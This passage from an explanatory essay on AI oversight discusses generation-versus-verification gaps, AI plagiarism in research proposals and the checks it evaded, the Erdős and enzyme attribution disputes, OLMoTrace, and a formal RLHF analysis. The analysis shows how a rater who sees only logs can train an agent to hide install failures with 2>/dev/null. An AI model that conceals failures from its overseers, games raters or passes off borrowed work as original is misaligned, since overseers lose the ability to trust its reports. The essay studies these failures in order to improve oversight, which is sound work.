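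The overseer would naturally check that y looks random. She might count the ones, look for repeated patterns, and compare y with the oracle's answers for as many seeds as she has time to try. But the agent can take a shortcut and still pass this test by picking a seed at random, querying the oracle once, and submitting the answer. Since the oracle's answers are random too, no statistical test can distinguish this y from one produced honestly.

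She could catch the shortcut by finding the seed, but there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds (about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸). Trying them all would take more than 10²² years at a billion billion questions a second. Being a million times faster than the agent would not help her, because the agent asked only one question. The task itself is small, with only about a million possible values of x, so her difficulty comes from not having the seed.

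Real copying is usually easier to detect, because there are fewer than 2¹⁶⁰ sources and they can often be searched. The model also limits the overseer to seeing y. If she had a record of the agent's questions to the oracle, one line would be enough to show that the agent had cheated.

### Do language models judge better than they produce?

Researchers can test Leike's assumption directly on language models, since the same model can both write answers and judge them. An early study, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024), seemed to count against the assumption, but it compared models with people, so it does not show that a model judges worse than it writes. On ten of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. GPT-4 always picked the correct summary of a news article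 when the alternatives were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Both models are now several generations old.

Most studies since then have found that models verify better than they generate, according to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026). The size of the gap between the two depends on the kind of task. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (*The Future of Facts*, 2026) distinguish factual gaps from computational ones, like the courier's route, and aesthetic ones, such as recognising great prose without being able to write it. They taught open models from four families 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged their recognition less than their recall.

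The researchers found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4. When they asked it for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right about half the time. When they proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Some of this difference comes from the format, because guessing works much better on a yes-or-no question than on an exact score. After the researchers retrained the open models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the new and the old answer when either was proposed. An overseer that did this would approve a report based on out-of-date information.

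*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests the computational case with the courier's problem, which mathematicians call finding a Hamiltonian cycle. A small language model trained to tell correct routes from incorrect ones did so accurately, but it could not generate a single correct route, even for maps it had trained on.

This is possible because such a judge scores an answer by how much training has raised its probability. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a billion to two in a billion and leaves a wrong route at one in a billion. The judge can now tell them apart because only the correct route's probability has doubled, but it will almost never produce that route itself.

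*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) tested language tasks that depend on unstated assumptions, and also found that models were better at judging outputs than at producing them. The difference was largest in open and mid-sized models.

Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are harder to judge. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts grade 888 model-written proofs and then asked models to do the same. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Its score on invalid proofs fell to 55.1% when it also had to identify the errors properly.

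GPT-5.5 scored highest at writing proofs, with 64.5 on undergraduate problems and 48.9 on doctoral exam problems. Comparing these scores with the judging scores can't establish how hard the two tasks are relative to each other, because the scores measure different things and, for the judging task, the researchers deliberately kept proofs that an AI checker had found difficult to classify. The results do show that a model can write many good proofs and still approve most of the bad ones it is given.

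Some of these failures may come from how people ask models to judge. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested six models on judging proofs for competition problems. Smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier ones, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof twice. With better prompts, a 35-billion-parameter model matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

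A grader's errors matter more when the writer can keep revising. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes systems in which one copy of a model writes a proof, another grades it, and the first revises it in response. The grader came to accept some flawed proofs, probably because the revisions had removed only the errors it could detect. Formal proofs, which software checks line by line, avoid this particular problem.

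Papers also use "generation-verification gap" in nearly opposite ways. For Davidson and colleagues, a large gap means that a model verifies better than it generates. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), a large gap means that the verifier often fails to select a correct attempt when the model has produced one. Suppose a model makes several attempts at each of 100 problems and gets at least one right on 90 of them, but the verifier selects a correct attempt on only 70. The gap is then 20 percentage points.

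These experiments mostly test the judge's ability rather than the effect of missing context. A model that grades a proof can see the whole proof, and a model that judges a basketball score draws on the same training as when it recalls one. Better results on such tests would be encouraging for overseers who lack skill, but we would learn little from them about the manager who has not seen the records.

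### Preparing the check in advance

An overseer can sometimes obtain the missing evidence before the agent starts work. Jason Wei points out in the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a difficult competition problem is trivial to mark with the answer key. A good set of tests makes solutions to some programming problems similarly easy to check. Without such preparation, tasks differ widely in how long checking takes compared with doing the work. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

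Wei argues that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI systems to do it. The tasks best suited to training have answers that everyone agrees on and that a checker can score within seconds, in large numbers and with little noise. It also helps if the scores show how good an answer is, not just whether it is right. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

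One task can have both verifiable and unverifiable parts. Wei says a layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works. This is true of what she can see, but she cannot tell by using the site whether it stores her password safely. If training rewards only what she can verify, it gives the agent no reason to protect the password.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than the other experiments to measuring how much missing context reduces a judge's accuracy. It compares language models' marks on answers to difficult mathematics questions with those of a reliable rule-based grader, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 when it judged the answers unaided and 0.98 when it had the reference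 answer. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, about 1/400 as many, scored 0.97 with the reference answer, so it judged more accurately than DeepSeek v3 did unaided.

A reference answer is unusually helpful context, since a judge who has one only needs to compare the output with it. It helps less when a question has many right answers. Chandak and colleagues point out that if the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, looking for a loop can be easier than deciding whether the drawing matches a reference.

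Somebody also has to write the answer key. *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, which studies lists of acceptable answers written by language models, notes that writing such a list is itself a generation task. A model may leave out an answer that it would recognise as acceptable if shown it. A judge who relies on the list will then mark that answer wrong, with nothing to suggest that the list is incomplete. For advice such as "do not renew," there is usually no key, and the manager would have to read the 400 pages to write one.

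## Originality in creative work, essays and discoveries

An overseer has no answer key for checking whether an essay is original. Christiano gives the example of a model trained to write novel critical analyses. Suppose the model writes an essay on a famous play. The overseer can judge most of the essay's qualities by checking the quotations, following the argument and seeing whether the prose is clear. But she cannot tell from the essay whether a critic made the same argument in 1974 in a journal she has never opened, so she would have to give it the same score for originality either way.

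Training on the overseer's scores can then favour borrowing. Suppose the model can write an original essay worth 6 out of 10, or rework the critic's article into one that reads like a 9. If she gives 0 to any essay whose source she recognises, reworking the article still scores higher on average unless she recognises at least one source in three.

A slightly cleverer overseer would still be unlikely to recognize what a model has borrowed. Suppose the model learned from ten million books and articles, and she has read 20,000 of them. If the model borrows from one at random, there is a 0.2% chance that she has read it. Doubling her reading would raise the chance to 0.4%. Her intelligence might make her suspicious of an essay that is much better than the model's usual work, but she would still have to find the source.

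She could search for the essay's phrases, which works well against direct copying. But suppose the critic wrote, "The nurse controls every entrance, and so she, rather than the prince, decides who learns what," and the model wrote, "Nobody reaches the stage without the nurse's help, which leaves her in charge of the play's secrets." The sentences make the same point but share no phrase longer than two words, so her search would miss the connection even if the 1974 article were indexed.

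Borrowed structure is even harder to find. The model could take the critic's method of asking who controls each entrance and apply it to a different play. Every sentence and the conclusion would be new, but the idea that made the essay interesting would be the critic's. Critics use one another's methods all the time, so the objection would be to the missing credit.

The 1974 article would be a short proof that the essay's argument is not new, but no comparable proof could show that the argument is new, just as none could show that the cat picture hides no message. The overseer has to search the literature to find out whether the argument is new. Because the model might have reached the argument without encountering the critic's article, she also has to know what the model read to find out whether it copied the argument.

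Readers' impressions are a poor guide to originality. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, cite two 2024 studies of AI-written poetry. In one, people struggled to tell the poems from human ones, and in the other, AI-written text contained substantial word-for-word matches with text on the web.

### Searching for the sources of research proposals

Gupta and Pruthi's own study concerns research proposals. In an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, experts scored proposals by people and by AI, and rated the AI ones as more novel. Those experts had no reason to suspect copying. Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 language processing researchers to assume that the proposals they read were plagiarised and to look for the sources.

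The experts examined 50 AI-written documents. Gupta and Pruthi used Si and colleagues' code to generate 36 of them, which were proposals on topics the experts knew well. Another four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and the last ten were showcase papers from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original work, to 5, for a method that corresponded point by point to one or two earlier papers. A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without crediting them.

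Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases where they could not reach the authors. The confirmed cases included two of Si and colleagues' four examples and three of the ten papers from The AI Scientist.

One of the four examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate how uncertain a language model is about its answers. The reviewers in the original experiment had not noticed that each part of the method matched a part of an existing paper, but with different vocabulary. For instance, the example called the existing paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph".

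The instruction to assume plagiarism may have made the experts too ready to find it. In four cases, researchers who wrote the source papers lowered the experts' score by two points or more, and the reported figures include these corrections. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources. They did not examine any human proposals in the same way, so the study cannot show that AI systems borrow more than researchers do. The AI proposals came from 2024 systems.

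It is unclear whether the model knew it was borrowing, though the overseer's problem is the same either way. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that it may have learned to disguise existing work. But nine of the 12 confirmed cases came from a process built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused when the researchers later asked it to plagiarise. The model may not have recognised what it was doing, or it may have learned to refuse only explicit requests.

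Si and colleagues' process already included a plagiarism check. For each proposal, a model searched the academic database Semantic Scholar, picked out the ten most similar papers, and compared each one with the proposal. The check removed only about 1% of proposals, and it passed documents that the experts later scored 5.

To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers. They then asked two models to detect the plagiarism, with different amounts of context:

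| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search tool | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised the copying when given the source, so their main difficulty was finding it. GPT-4o may have done better when given only the proposal because it had written the disguised versions. Every proposal in the test was plagiarised, so the figures do not show how often the models would call an original one plagiarised.

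Two specialised tools did worse. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, a search system with a database of 45 million papers, caught none of the 36 disguised proposals the researchers gave them. On the documents with confirmed plagiarism, OpenScholar suggested the true source once and Turnitin never did.

Some of the missing context would be easy to provide. Si and colleagues' process begins by retrieving papers for the model to read, so an overseer who had a list of these papers could compare the proposal with each one before searching further. She would still miss sources that the model remembered from training. In the researchers' informal trials, asking the model for citations did not fill this gap, because the model mostly named a few well-known papers.

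### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Mathematicians also find it hard to tell whether someone has already solved a problem. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president of science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of these problems, which he called "previously unsolved", and had partly advanced 11 more. He deleted the post, which The Decoder later quoted.

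GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had entered one of the problems into ChatGPT and received a reference to a paper that solved it. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to look for solutions to others. Sellke's post described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. That was accurate, but Weil changed the phrase to "unsolved".

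Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025).

The searches were still useful. Bloom had not known about these papers, so anyone who relied on his list might have spent months on a problem with a published solution. In the following months, AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved. Most of that help was literature search, though in many cases the models also combined existing theorems into a solution.

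Readers of Weil's post did not know where the solutions came from, and many would not have known what "open" meant on Bloom's site. Checking the proofs would not have told them whether the solutions were new, since a published proof can also be correct. The dispute was easy to settle because GPT-5's output was a reference to a paper. If GPT-5 had written out the same proof without the reference, Bloom would have been one of the people best placed to object, but by his own account he did not know the paper existed.

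### The enzyme dispute

A dispute in September 2026 has been much harder to settle because the possible source was unpublished. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's Claude agents found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, was also first noticed as an odd repeating sequence in bacterial DNA.

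About 950 agents spent 21 hours looking for new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They selected 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed these down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that attack bacteria. Scientists at Anthropic then analysed and tested the finding, but they do not yet know what this genetic system does.

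Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The photo caption in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, adds that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the same report, Mestre said he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of manuscripts about the enzymes to Claude.

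Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the reverse transcriptase itself. It says the new finding is that the repeats sit beside the enzyme and may form a system with it.

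Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove it. He offers two explanations in a CNN report that Scripps News ran as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Information about his research may somehow have become part of the model's training. The explanation he considers more plausible is that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested.

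Testing each part of this dispute would require different records. Dated copies of Mestre's drafts could show whether he had described the repeats before Anthropic did, but someone would have to examine the training data to find out whether Claude had learned from them. The full prompts and the agents' logs could show how much the scientists contributed. Anthropic's biologists say they asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase. That would have given the agents a family of enzymes to study, but much less help than an instruction to look for repeats beside the gene. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists.

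The two groups could also have made the same discovery independently. Mestre says his group analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says the AI found for itself. People who search the same data for unusual enzymes may well notice the same pattern, and it is not unusual for separate groups of scientists to reach the same result. The close match between the findings is therefore weak evidence of copying. Even if the groups worked independently, Mestre could have been first.

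### Proofs that are correct but may not be new

In mathematics, a computer can check whether some proofs are correct, so their originality can be considered separately. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote after being given about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as forming 372 families of related results. Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

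Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of results have a complete Lean proof, but that nobody has yet confirmed that the formal problem statements match the original ones. Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If a problem asks for a positive number with some property, and the formal version doesn't exclude zero, Lean may accept a proof that uses zero and doesn't solve the original problem.

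The other results depend on human checking for now. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in research mathematics.

A formal proof does not establish that a result is new, as Techno-Science notes. If GPT-5 had translated one of the published Erdős solutions into Lean and left out the reference, the software would rightly have accepted it as a correct proof of the right statement.

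When a problem is famous, its fame is good evidence that a solution is new. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed solution to the free group factor problem, which has been open since the 1940s. Specialists would almost certainly know if someone had already solved it. A minor question that few people follow is more like the problems on Bloom's list, where "open" may mean only that no one has found the paper containing the solution.

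AI search could help with those minor questions, as GPT-5 did with the Erdős problems. An open problem has a definite statement, so the search is for a paper that proves it. In Gupta and Pruthi's results, search tools often missed the source, but they were working from disguised research proposals, which give no such clue to what the source was about.

A new theorem can also depend on an idea that the model took from its prompt or another source. Leech and colleagues found prompts and condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. International Business Times, citing Scientific American, reported that OpenAI had not published the prompts. OpenAI says most of the results came from one fixed procedure, which would make hints tailored to individual problems less likely, but readers cannot check the prompts for most of the results.

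### Tracing text to training data

If the developer makes the training data available, an overseer can search it for the source of an output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this within seconds for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The training data for one of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace first finds every stretch of the model's response that appears word for word in the training data. It ignores any stretch that lies inside a longer match or runs past the end of a sentence. To do this quickly, it uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows each position. It looks up where the response from a given word onward would fall in this order, and the longest match must start at one of the two neighbouring entries. Similarly, the dictionary words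 that share the most opening letters with a misspelt word are next to the place where it would go.

Most of these matches are uninteresting, so the program then picks out the unusual ones. For a stretch of n tokens, it calculates

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the share of the training data made up by that token. It keeps the stretches with the lowest P. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the data give P = 10⁻¹⁰, while three that each make up one part in 100,000 give 10⁻¹⁵, so the program prefers the shorter but rarer phrase. The number of stretches it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, or 23 for a response of average length in Liu and colleagues' tests.

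For each remaining stretch, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents that contain it, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping stretches and merges extracts from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents by how much distinctive vocabulary they share with the prompt and the whole response, and highlights the matches for the user.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same phrase in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. A reader without the tool might have credited the model with the phrase. But the match does not show that the model took the phrase from there, since many people could write those words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for its claims.

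OLMoTrace searches for exact matches, so it fails when text is reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code whose variable and function names had been changed. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. The new names had broken these passages into short pieces that also appeared in many other programs.

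An overseer who sees only a final answer may have nothing to trace to the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo model's answers to moral questions in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data, and 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, compared with about 1% in its decisions. The decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference. The low overall match is evidence against extensive copying, but the model could still have reworded arguments from its training data.

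OLMoTrace also searches only the model's training data, so it would miss a source that an agent found on the web during the task, unless the same text was in that data. Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot run such a search on their models.

Exact search is more useful when someone already suspects a particular source. In the enzyme dispute, an auditor with access to Claude's training data could search it for distinctive sentences from Mestre's drafts, regardless of how Claude worded its finding. A match would show that the drafts were in the training data, but not that they led Claude to the discovery. If there were no match, the data could still contain a reworded version.

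## What training rewards when raters see only part of what happened

The person rating an AI agent may see little of what it did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches an agent in this situation. Their main example is an agent that installs software for a user who sees only the log.

### What the reward model learns

During a task, the agent passes through a sequence of states, s. A state includes everything that matters about the situation, such as which programs are installed on the computer and what the agent has just done to it. The rater sees only an observation of each state, and O(s) is the sequence of observations from the whole run. Different runs can produce the same observations. For example, a log may contain no errors because the agent did nothing or because it discarded the error messages.

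The true return G(s) is the total value to the rater of the states in a run s. She sees only an observation o, so she can't know G(s) directly. Instead, she forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability she gives to each run s′ that could have produced o. She then estimates the run's value by averaging G(s′) over those runs, weighted by these probabilities.

In RLHF, a rater often compares two runs instead of scoring one. Lang and colleagues assume that she prefers the first with probability σ(βd), where d is how much more she thinks it is worth than the second, β measures how consistently she chooses, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If β is 1 and she thinks the first run is worth 1 point more, she prefers it about 73% of the time. With enough comparisons, the trainer can infer the 1-point difference from that percentage.

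However, a standard reward model treats her choice as a comparison of the runs themselves. It credits the difference to what the agent did, when it really reflects what she thought the agent did. Up to a constant that makes no difference to training, it learns

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where the sum covers every run s′ that she considers possible. This derivation assumes unlimited comparisons.

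Training then searches for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs. Below, π is a policy, J(π) is its average true return and J_obs(π) is its average G_obs. If the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J even if she saw nothing, because she could calculate the policy's expected return. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so what she learned about an earlier version may no longer be true.

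### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can value a run too highly or not highly enough. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error E⁺ and the underestimation error E⁻ as

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)),

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Averaging these over the runs that a policy produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π).

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference policy, if it has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs, meaning that the rater overestimates it more and it looks better. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower Ē⁻ but also a lower J, meaning that the rater underestimates it less but it performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

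Besides the assumptions above about the rater and the data, their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If a policy π* has the highest possible J but not the highest J_obs, and a policy π_obs has the highest J_obs but not the highest J, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with π*.

The proof is short. For any run, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over runs gives

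J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. This difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, so Ē⁺ must rise, Ē⁻ must fall, or both. If Ē⁺ rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, which also requires J_obs to rise. If Ē⁻ falls, it meets the definition of overjustification, which also requires J to fall.

The theorem does not specify the size of the loss, which could be tiny or enormous. The term "deceptive" also does not imply that the agent intends to deceive anyone. In the earlier choice between actions P and Q, always choosing P counts as deceptive inflation, even though the overseer's average score for P is correct.

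An auditor who only checked whether raters overestimate the agent could miss the problem. Suppose action A is worth 10 but looks the same as B, which is worth −100. Action C is worth 6 and looks the same as D, which is worth 4. A rater who considers all four equally likely gives A or B a value of −45 and C or D a value of 5, so the agent learns to choose C. The rater underestimates C by 1 point but still gets 4 points less than A would have provided. Lang and colleagues give several examples like this one and conclude that how misleading a policy is and how bad it is can vary independently.

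### Installing software when the rater sees only the log

In the main example, the agent installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and then CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the chip. Installing the drivers is worth 1. Installing CUDA is worth another 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The log normally shows whether each installation worked, but the agent can add a short instruction, 2>/dev/null, that discards error messages, so the log shows only successes. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure subtracts a further r.

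If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, either the agent stopped after the drivers, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Her suspicion, p_H, is the probability she gives to a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − r, so she values this log at 1 − p_H(5 + r). The table shows the results when r is 1.

| Chance that CUDA installs | What the agent does after the drivers | True return | Return expected by a rater with 50% suspicion | Return expected by a rater with 90% suspicion |
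|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Tries CUDA and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Tries CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

Trying CUDA is worthwhile if it succeeds more than one time in three, so at a 50% chance of success the agent should try it and log any errors. But a rater with 50% suspicion values a logged failure at −4 and a silent log at −2, so the agent gains 2 points by hiding a failure and learns to do so. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater values the hidden failure at −2 when its true value is −5. A rater with 90% suspicion values a silent log at −4.4, which is lower than the −4 for a logged failure, so the agent learns to log its errors.

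The agent switches to honest logs when p_H passes 5/(5 + r), or about 83% when r is 1. With r at 1, a rater who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure still teaches the agent to conceal failures. The threshold is lower if she minds hidden failures more. When r is 20, for example, suspicion above 20% is enough.

Lang and colleagues keep the rater's suspicion fixed, but real raters learn from experience. While the agent hides every failure, the rater has good reason to suspect any log that shows no errors. Once her suspicion has trained the agent to log errors, she stops finding hidden failures, and after a while she may reasonably start to assume that a log without errors means nothing failed. Training would then reward hiding failures again.

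When CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the rater won't teach it to do so, however strongly she suspects that a silent log hides errors. Trying CUDA with errors hidden produces either the same silent log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better to her than stopping. With 50% suspicion, she teaches the agent to try CUDA and hide the errors. With 90% suspicion, she teaches it to try CUDA openly, which fails nine times in ten but shows her that it hid nothing. This second result is overjustification, because the agent accepts a true return of −2.5 instead of 1 to avoid stopping, which looks to her like a return of −4.4.

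Recording the agent's commands as well as their output would solve the problem in this example, because the rater could then tell all three policies apart. But Lang and colleagues expect the same effect in larger systems, where logs have thousands of lines and a rater may not have time to read them.

### When silence could mean success

In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and by default the log records only NumPy's errors. If the log mentions Python but not NumPy, either NumPy installed without trouble or the agent never tried to install it. The agent can turn on verbose logging, which proves that NumPy installed but produces a long log that the rater would prefer not to see.

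Under Lang and colleagues' formulas, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 5 − r and a failure −1, all compared with stopping after Python. If NumPy installs half the time and r is 1, a quiet attempt is worth 2 on average and a verbose one 1.5, so the agent should try quietly.

If the rater is 90% confident that a silent log means success, she values one at 4.5. The agent can get this score every time by skipping the NumPy installation, while a quiet attempt averages only 1.75 because it sometimes fails visibly, so the agent learns to skip. If she is only 10% confident, skipping scores 0.5, a quiet attempt −0.25 and a verbose one 1.5, so the agent learns to be verbose. As her confidence rises, the agent switches from being verbose to skipping at 30%. It never learns to make a quiet attempt, whatever her confidence, because skipping always produces a silent log and a quiet attempt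 does so only when it works.

Skipping NumPy counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, even though the agent justifies nothing. It lowers the true return and removes the quiet successes that raters underestimate, and the definition of overjustification requires nothing more.

Lang and colleagues trained agents on both examples with a simulated rater. The CUDA agent changed its behaviour exactly where the formula predicts, but the NumPy agent departed from the prediction in four of the settings they tried. These results are a test of the algebra and can't show that people form beliefs in this way.

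The simulated rater compares her estimates sensibly, and real people may do worse. In some cases, no way of choosing between observations would lead the agent to learn the best action. Suppose the best action usually looks the same as a slightly worse one, but occasionally produces a visibly different outcome. If she favours the shared appearance, the agent learns the slightly worse action, because it produces that appearance every time. If she favours the different outcome, the agent learns to produce that instead.

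### If the trainer knows what the rater believes

The problem arises partly because the trainer assumes the rater saw everything. If the trainer instead knows the rater's belief B exactly, the trainer can use the rater's choices to infer how she values each observation, up to a constant, and then look for a return function that would explain those values. This works if only one return function fits.

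To find out when that happens, write B as a matrix with a row for each possible sequence of observations and a column for each run. The product BG then lists her estimates. If G′ is a change to the return function for which BG′ = 0, she makes the same choices with or without it. The trainer can rule out some of these changes, because a run's return has to be a sum of rewards for its states. Lang and colleagues call the changes that remain the *ambiguity*,

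ker B ∩ im Γ,

where ker B contains every G′ with BG′ = 0, and im Γ contains every return function that some set of state rewards can produce. They prove that feedback determines the return function up to a constant exactly when the ambiguity contains nothing but zero.

In the NumPy example, the feedback is enough to work out how the rater values the runs. She can confuse only two of them, a quiet success and stopping after Python, and the trainer can calculate the value of stopping from runs she recognises. The value of installing Python and stopping equals the value of installing Python and then failing with NumPy, minus the value of failing with NumPy alone, plus the value of doing nothing. If the rater values a silent log 4.5 points above stopping and is 90% confident that a silent log means success, a quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 points more than stopping.

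In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Her choices therefore reveal only the average value she places on the two kinds of success. If she considers them equally likely, her feedback fits the true value of 10 for each, but it fits equally well if a success is worth 0 with error messages on and 20 with them off. Even a trainer who knew exactly what the rater believed could settle on the second answer, which would teach the agent to hide errors.

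Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with training that took account of the rater's belief in four cases. Ordinary RLHF selected the wrong policy in all four. The other method selected the right one in three and failed in the fourth because of ambiguity, meaning that more than one return function fit the feedback. One of the three successes was also a CUDA case with remaining ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also found an example in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

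When there is no ambiguity, small enough mistakes about the rater's belief cause only small mistakes about the return. How small the mistakes about belief must be depends on the case. If the trainer in the NumPy example assumes that the rater is 85% confident when she is really 90% confident, the estimated value of a quiet success rises from 5 to about 5.3. If the trainer assumes 5% when she is really 10% confident, the estimate rises from 5 to 10.

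### Describing a rater's beliefs in practice

Nobody could write down B for a real agent, because a rater doesn't assign a probability to every possible sequence of thousands of steps. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe her beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security vulnerability. Let λᵢ(s) be how much of feature i a run really has, εᵢ(o) how much of it she believes is there, and Rᵢ how much she values it. Then

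true return = Σ λᵢ(s) Rᵢ,

her rating = Σ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ.

This also covers a rater who sees everything but lacks the skill to judge it.

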